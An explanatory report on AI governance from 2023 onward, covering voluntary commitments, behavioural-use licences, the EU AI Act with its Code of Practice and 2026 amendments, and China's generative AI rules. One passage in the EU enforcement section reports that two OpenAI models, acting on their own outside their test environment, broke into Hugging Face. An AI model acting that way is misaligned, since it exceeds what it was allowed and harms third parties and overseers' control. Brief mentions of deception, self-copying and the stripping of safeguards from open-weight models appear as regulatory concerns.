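# Government and industry initiatives for AI safety in 2023: laws, voluntary commitments and behavioural-use licences

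## What kinds of rules for AI were on offer in 2023?

In 2023 governments, companies and non-profit groups issued many rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which differed widely in legal force. The European Union negotiated a comprehensive statute, and China's regulations for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) took effect. The United States and the United Kingdom relied mostly on company promises, official guidance and existing government powers. Developers and research groups added their own principles and licences that let people use a model only if they avoid listed harmful uses.

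### Why 2023 was crowded

Many rules without legal force already existed. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes most of the preceding decade in Western democracies as an era of soft law: principles, guidance, standards and codes that state expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. (Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that such rules address.) The paper cites Carlos Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, who counted 634 soft-law programmes as of 2019, about 95 per cent of them published since 2015. Most of these documents were abstract and covered the same topics, chiefly transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would remain the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future.

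But pressure for firmer rules was growing. Hadfield and Clark date the shift to about 2020, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which political campaigners exploited data from millions of Facebook profiles. Then in November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of people could try, and regulation became urgent.

ChatGPT ran on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Regulators usually test a product according to its purpose, so a medical device faces different tests from a car. But a foundation model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a letter, write software or sort job applications, and as Hadfield and Clark argue, its engineers cannot foresee and test every use. This is the case for regulating the model itself as well as its uses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose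 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all.

Legal definitions of foundation models vary. The EU's near equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model", which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. American officials used a narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One such task is helping non-experts to make biological weapons.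 A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter it, block a user or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, other people hold copies that nobody can recall, and they can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. A rule for open-weight models therefore has to take effect before release or accompany the files, as a licence is meant to do.

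### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Roughly in order of legal force, the instruments on offer were principles, guidance, technical standards, voluntary commitments, licences and contracts, executive orders, and statutes.

A principle states a value or a goal without specifying how to achieve it. Governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups all write them. Principles are not binding, and breaching one leads to embarrassment at most. In December 2023, for instance, a ministerial summit of 29 nations in New Delhi endorsed the "trustworthy, responsible, sustainable and human-centred use of AI" (quoted by the computer scientist Deepak P. in *AI Safety*, 2024). Principles can still influence law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, although the recommendation on AI from the OECD,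 an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is not binding.

Lawyers also use "principle" to mean a broadly worded requirement, as opposed to a specific rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad requirement that AI systems be safe and secure with a specific one that developers test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. A statute or a company's promise can be worded either way, and how specific it is does not determine whether it is legally binding.

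Guidance is advice from a public body. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework to help organisations find and manage the risks of AI systems they build or use. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the framework.

Technical standards are more exact because they specify a procedure or property that an auditor can check. Private standards bodies write most of them, with heavy industry participation. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) classes it as soft law. A firm that falls short may lose a certificate or a customer, but it breaks no law.

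A legislature can give a standard legal effect by referring to it in a statute. The EU did so in the AI Act, and drafting of the standards began in May 2023, before the Act was final. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. This arrangement is called co-regulation, in which the law sets the duty and an industry code or standard supplies the method of meeting it. Hadfield and Clark object that many of the choices involved are not technical. How much risk to accept in return for efficiency is a political judgement, and co-regulation can pass it from elected legislators to private committees.

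A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a named company, often made at a government's request, that no court is set up to enforce. It covers only the companies that make it, and the usual consequence of a breach is bad publicity. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. The White House summary, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), sets no minimum amount of testing and names no body to check that testing happens. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

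A licence or contract is a private document with legal consequences, which the developer writes to bind whoever accepts it. If a user breaks the terms, the developer can withdraw permission and may sue, but no public authority steps in on the developer's behalf. A behavioural-use licence permits use of a model, code or data on condition that the user avoids listed harms. When Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, for example, the licence included a list of forbidden uses.

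An executive order is a written directive from the US president, usually to federal agencies, whose officials must carry it out. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 mostly instructed agencies, but it also placed disclosure duties directly on companies that develop especially powerful models or acquire very large computing clusters, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) describes as unusual. For the duty to share safety-test results, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). A president cannot create a penalty by order alone, so any penalty for a company that refused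 would also have to come from a statute.

Binding law includes statutes, which legislatures pass, and regulations, which ministries issue under statutory powers. Both apply to everyone within their scope, whether or not they agree, and breaches can lead to fines or other legal penalties. The AI Act was still a draft throughout 2023. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect that August. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), they placed duties on providers concerning what their systems generate.

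None of the year's international declarations had comparable force. The only binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, opened for signature only in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force.

### What "voluntary" means

People apply the word "voluntary" to several of these instruments, and it means something different in each case. A company that signs a commitment chooses to make the promise and afterwards chooses, day by day, whether to keep it. A person who downloads a model under a licence is also free to walk away at the start. Having accepted, that person is supposed to be bound, and can face a claim for breach. (Whether a court would uphold the claim is a separate matter.)

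A firm may choose not to follow a harmonised European standard, but it must still meet the legal duty behind the standard and show compliance some other way.

### The main events of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| March | The UK government publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
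| May | Work begins on technical standards for the EU's AI Act |
| June | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act |
| July | Meta releases Llama 2 under its own licence |
| 21 July | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
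| August | China's Interim Measures for generative AI services take effect |
| 12 September | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 30 October | The G7 countries publish a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| 1–2 November | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
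| November | The UK and the US announce AI safety institutes |
| December | EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act |
| December | The Global Partnership on AI holds its ministerial summit in New Delhi |

### Whether a measure binds and whether it works

A lawyer can usually tell whether a measure is binding by reading it and checking the authority behind it. Judging whether it works means finding out whether developers tested more, released systems more carefully or caused less harm than they otherwise would have. People often confuse the two questions and treat the number of binding rules as a measure of safety.

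Judged by the number of provisions, the 2021 forecast about soft law has been fairly accurate. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer (which excludes the US and China) and found that, as of July 2026, only 22 per cent were in binding law. They note that their data cover what each instrument requires, not whether companies file the reports, whether authorities act on them, or whether firms treat a weak-looking obligation as binding in practice.

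A binding duty can achieve little if the receiving authority lacks the staff, expertise or powers to respond. Almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in the same sample have the power to act on what they find. Some safety work also happens without a legal duty. Schuett and colleagues note that leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities and adopting policies for extreme risks. They still advise governments against relying on this, because market incentives push developers to underinvest in safety and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Their argument seems right but incomplete. A promise to continue an existing practice is easy to keep, so keeping it is weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

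Measures also differ in their aims. Deepak P. gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with gender or race, and offers no rationale. A duty to share safety-test results with the government could bind every major developer and help to catch a model that assists with biological weapons, but still leave that applicant with no way to find out why they were rejected.

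## What did the European Union's AI Act require of AI developers?

The EU wrote its AI Act partly to protect people such as job applicants. The Act classes software that sorts CVs as "high-risk", so developers of such software must control its risks, document how it works and let a person oversee it. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models already face fines if they break the Act's rules. In 2023, three governments had tried to leave such models to codes of conduct instead.

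Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. The "deployer", such as the employer who uses the CV software, has lighter duties. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they supply systems to the European market or an organisation in the EU uses their systems' output, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

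### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

The Act bans some practices outright. For example, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

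That ban applies to systems built to produce such material and to systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that introduced the ban, lists "usage restrictions" as one possible safeguard, alongside filters, refusal training and abuse detection. But safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A licence clause forbidding such images would probably not be enough on its own.

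High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have the heaviest duties. Some of these systems have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data that meets quality criteria, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market.

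The Act relies heavily on the developer's own judgement, even for the uses it lists as high-risk. Among these, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so the maker of a CV-sorting tool assesses its own product. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It must then record its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

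The rejected applicant would gain a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. But this right depends on the high-risk classification, so it has little practical use before December 2027.

Some other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must label it. In an example from 高, a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose advertisements must put up a notice. All remaining systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk and have no specific duties.

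The fines reflect these levels. *Chapter II*, part of an unofficial guide to the Act, gives the maximum for a banned practice as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of the high-risk or transparency duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent, and giving authorities false information can bring fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €3.5 billion for a banned practice and up to €1.5 billion for failing to label its output.

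### How foundation models came into the Act

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no separate rules for foundation models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. That position extended the proposal to "general-purpose AI systems" but left the detailed requirements for them to a later Commission act.

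The European Parliament's negotiating position, which it endorsed on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, went further and covered foundation models of any size. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to document their models and register them in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

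The Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text. By October they were moving towards a tiered scheme, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. The news outlet Euractiv reported that a technical meeting on 10 November broke up early because large member states now opposed any rules for foundation models. About a week later, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing how its model works and its capabilities and limits. A governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could add them later if companies kept breaking the code.

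The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate only its uses. They also objected to imposing untested rules on a technology that was changing quickly. They had an industrial motive too, since France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young developers that hoped to compete with the American companies and lobbied against the model rules. Relative to its size, a start-up with a few dozen employees faces much higher compliance costs than Google.

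Parliament's negotiators and many AI researchers replied that the companies building on a model cannot repair it. A firm that makes a hiring tool from another company's model has no access to the training data and may not know how the developer tested the model. Under the joint paper, that firm would have had the legal duties, while the developer would have had none that a court could enforce. For this reason, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted model developers to share those duties. Relying on developers' promises could also put a company that kept a costly promise at a disadvantage to a rival that did not.

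The argument for regulating uses works well enough for CV-sorting, where an identifiable employer uses the model and can answer for the result, but it works badly for weapons. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen will not comply with rules for deployers, and the developer is best placed to test for that ability before release. The worry about costs was more persuasive, but it supports lighter rules for small developers and does little to justify exempting the largest. If the three governments had succeeded, it would have been a clear case of forestalling, in which a voluntary measure makes a binding law less likely, later or weaker.

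Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Developers of all general-purpose models would have some legal duties. Those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have more, and the Act would presume such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations (ten million billion billion). This gave the three governments part of what they wanted, because the heaviest duties would fall on only a few developers. The deal also kept codes, but as a way for developers to meet their legal duties. President Macron was still unhappy, and warned within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent or produce.

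According to European Sources Online, the Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What developers of general-purpose models must do

In its published answers to questions from providers, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and a model that meets both criteria may still not count as general-purpose if it does only one narrow task.

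The provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, including details of training and energy use, for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises models) to request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training;
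- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Open-source developers can avoid the two documentation duties and the need for a representative if they publish the model's weights and architecture, make no money from it, and use a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. Whether they qualify can therefore depend on how the Commission interprets any use restrictions in the licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

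The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm), and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the 10^25 threshold or after it learns that the model will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

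A developer can predict a model's training computation before training begins, so the threshold is easy to apply. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

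There is a larger gap in the rules for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission set this threshold high so that ordinary adaptation would not require paperwork. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computation, so a person who does it will rarely become a provider under the Act.

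### The AI Pact

These duties would not begin for years, so in November 2023, while the text was still in dispute, the Commission invited companies to join an "AI Pact" and start complying early. By late September 2024, more than a hundred companies had signed pledges, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple or Meta.

Every signatory promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify which of its systems were likely to be high-risk, and promote "AI literacy" among its staff. More than half also made further promises, such as labelling deepfakes or ensuring human oversight. The pledges had no legal force, and the core ones committed companies to little more than preparation, such as listing high-risk systems, which does not in itself make those systems safer.

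The literacy pledge became a legal duty in February 2025, when the Act began requiring providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026 the EU softened this to a duty to take measures that support literacy, with no obligation to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council said they made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

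### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a method for doing this, an example of co-regulation. Independent experts drafted it with comments from around a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

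The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits developers, among other things, to respect website owners' machine-readable instructions to keep crawlers away. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It commits them to set out in advance the level of risk they will accept, and to test for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. They then send the AI Office a report on each model.

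A developer that signs the Code and follows it can cite this as evidence of compliance. It does not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for a standard on general-purpose models. The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Act also tells the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

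A developer that does not sign the Code must show that it meets the same duties by "alternative adequate means". The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct non-signers to report how they intend to comply, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. The guidelines also suggest that non-signers compare their own measures with the Code's, so in practice the Code is the benchmark for them too.

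The Commission's August 2025 list had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European start-ups that had fought the model rules in 2023, also signed the Code. Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

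Meta's objection has some merit. If a code goes further than the law, and the regulator then measures non-signers against it, its drafters have in effect extended the law without a vote. Developers do have a remedy, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer confident of its position can refuse the Code's extra requirements and defend that choice in court, though few will want to be the first to do so.

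### What applies in December 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Date | What begins to apply |
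|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the model duties; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
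| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as CV-sorting |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of standards. European Parliament Research reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Many governments were also late. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

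Because of the delay, the high-risk rules, which the joint paper would have kept, do not yet apply. The model rules, which three governments had wanted to leave to a code, are now enforceable law. Co-regulation explains much of this difference, because the model rules could start with a code that took less than a year to write, but the high-risk rules depended on formal standards.

Not everyone thinks that the Omnibus changed much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU only bought itself time. That is fair as a description of the duties, most of which survive. But the extra time has lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to every further unit of the same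 model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. (If a public authority is meant to use the system, it must comply by August 2030.)

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents and order a provider to correct a problem. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and whistleblowers can use a confidential channel.

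The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a company's own chatbot, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A company under investigation may offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. A company that breaks them faces a fine and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The original Act already allowed the Commission to accept binding commitments from developers of models with systemic risk. The pledges in the AI Pact, by contrast, are not enforceable.

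The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a change from the previous year's cooperative approach. Its author, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the Office, writes that the Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model has systemic risk, prepared its documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

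An incident in July 2026 had already raised doubts about how much the Office would learn. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, and OpenAI had signed the Code. It is less clear whether the break-in met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which centres on harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights.

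The Office is also small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

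## What did China require of generative AI services?

China's rules for generative AI took effect before the EU had agreed on its own rules. They make the company behind a public chatbot or image generator responsible for what the system produces, and they require many of these companies to test the system and file it with the government. The tests mostly concern content, including political content, and focus much less on dangers such as weapons or loss of control, which Chinese officials and companies have addressed mainly in statements and promises.

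### Deepfakes came first

China's central government issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using algorithms to create or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, so the rules applied to chatbots as well as face-swapping apps.

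A provider must check each user's identity, for instance by phone number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish anything. It must review what users enter and what the system produces, and report illegal material to the authorities. If the system can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is edited and get that person's consent.

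Every output must carry a mark that does not interfere with use. Output that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice, must also carry a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove the mark or the label. App stores must check that a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing, and must act against apps that break the rules.

### The Interim Measures

In July 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other central government bodies issued rules specifically for generative AI. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies build on. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take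 technical measures against it, such as blocking.

The Measures do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore do not apply to an employer that uses a model internally to sort job applications, which the EU lists as a high-risk use, or to a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it private. The Measures do not mention open-weight models, but their definition of a provider includes anyone who runs a public service on one, whether or not they trained it.

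Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal values. It forbids violent, obscene and false content, as well as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination, from choosing training data to running the service.

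Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company can hardly excuse an illegal answer by saying that a user asked for it. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

In training, providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property, and must have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

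Providers must also sign a service agreement with registered users, setting out each side's rights and duties, so the law relies partly on private terms to control users. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act under the law and the agreement, for example by warning the user or cutting off access. It must then keep the records and report the matter.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could sway public opinion or move people to act together. In an algorithm filing, a company gives the regulator information about its system. The procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed.

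The Measures set no fines of their own. Regulators apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

### What changed after the April draft

The CAC had published a draft for comment on 11 April. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation of the draft by Stanford University's DigiChina project, lets readers compare the two texts.

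China's draft rules required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to ensure the accuracy of their training data. No developer could have complied, because language models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods. The final rules require providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

The draft also required a security assessment of every service offered to the public. The final text requires one only for services that could affect public opinion, but this change has made less difference than the wording suggests. *AI Safety in China*, a review of developments in 2024, describes registration as compulsory for publicly available chatbots and image generators, and compares the process to a licensing regime.

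The final version dropped several other provisions. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat prohibited content, and banned them from profiling users based on what they typed. It required users to give their real identities, which the deep synthesis rules already did. It also set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000 at most) where other laws set no penalty. The final version kept the power to suspend a service, which was a greater threat to a large company than these fines.

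The change in scope is harder to judge because the draft is ambiguous. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only research and development intended to serve the public. The final text explicitly exempts work that does not reach the public.

The final Measures are stricter than the draft in one respect. They require providers to report illegal content or users to the authorities, which the draft did not.

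### How companies test for prohibited content

In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which turned the general duties into a list of checks. Engineers cannot directly test whether a model "harms the nation's image". Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu AI and state institutes helped draft the document. A company that files a service is supposed to assess the service against these requirements and submit a report.

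The arrangement resembles the EU's co-regulation, but TC260 sets the pass marks itself, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets each developer state how much risk it will accept. TC260 lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

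| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed at that sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks | 160 |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the 31 risks | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
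| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The company tests three samples of answers, using human reviewers for one, a list of at least 10,000 keywords for another, and a classification model for the third.

These pass marks limit only the overall rate of failure, so a model can pass while failing completely on a single risk. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 2,000 test questions, including the minimum of 50 on the promotion of ethnic hatred. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. If the model answers all 25 unacceptably and everything else properly, it scores 97.5 per cent and passes easily. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern ethnic hatred, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and the model can answer up to 15 that it should refuse and still pass.

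Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A general-purpose chatbot therefore has to discuss Chinese politics without producing the prohibited content.

TC260 also requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to use one that has been through the filing process. A Chinese company could not, for example, base a public chatbot on an American model that nobody had filed in China. The provider must monitor its users and take measures, such as suspending service, when someone enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

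The company may carry out the assessment itself, but the people responsible for the company, the safety work and the legal review must sign the report. A company that misses some requirements can report that it "partially" meets them if it explains why. TC260 does not specify how the regulator should respond to such a report.

A national standard replaced much of this detail in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the market regulator (SAMR) and the national standards body (SAC), keeps the pass marks in the table and adds checks for hidden backdoors in models. But it moves most of the marks to an appendix "for reference", leaving only the 90 per cent mark for answers in the main text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced, given how fiercely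 Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### Which harms the rules leave out

In one passage of its 2024 document, TC260 addresses more extreme dangers. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably count as illegal content under one of the 31 risks, but a company does not have to check whether its model can provide them. The main text of the 2025 standard does not repeat the passage.

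The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise find that the Interim Measures focus mainly on the safety and security of information in public-facing services. That focus makes sense if the regulator's main worry is what a chatbot might tell millions of people, but it is less suited to a model that is dangerous because of what it can do for one skilled user, or before its release. The Interim Measures have no equivalent of the EU's computing threshold to bring such a model to the regulator's attention.

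The 2023 rules also contained little about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, or companion chatbots. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the growth of companion services has raised concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among minors and older people.

### Principles for the world and promises from companies

China's international statements covered some of the dangers that its domestic rules had left out. On 18 October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a set of principles for all countries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which gives them in full, calls for testing based on levels of risk, AI that "always remains under human control", and joint efforts to keep the technology from terrorists.

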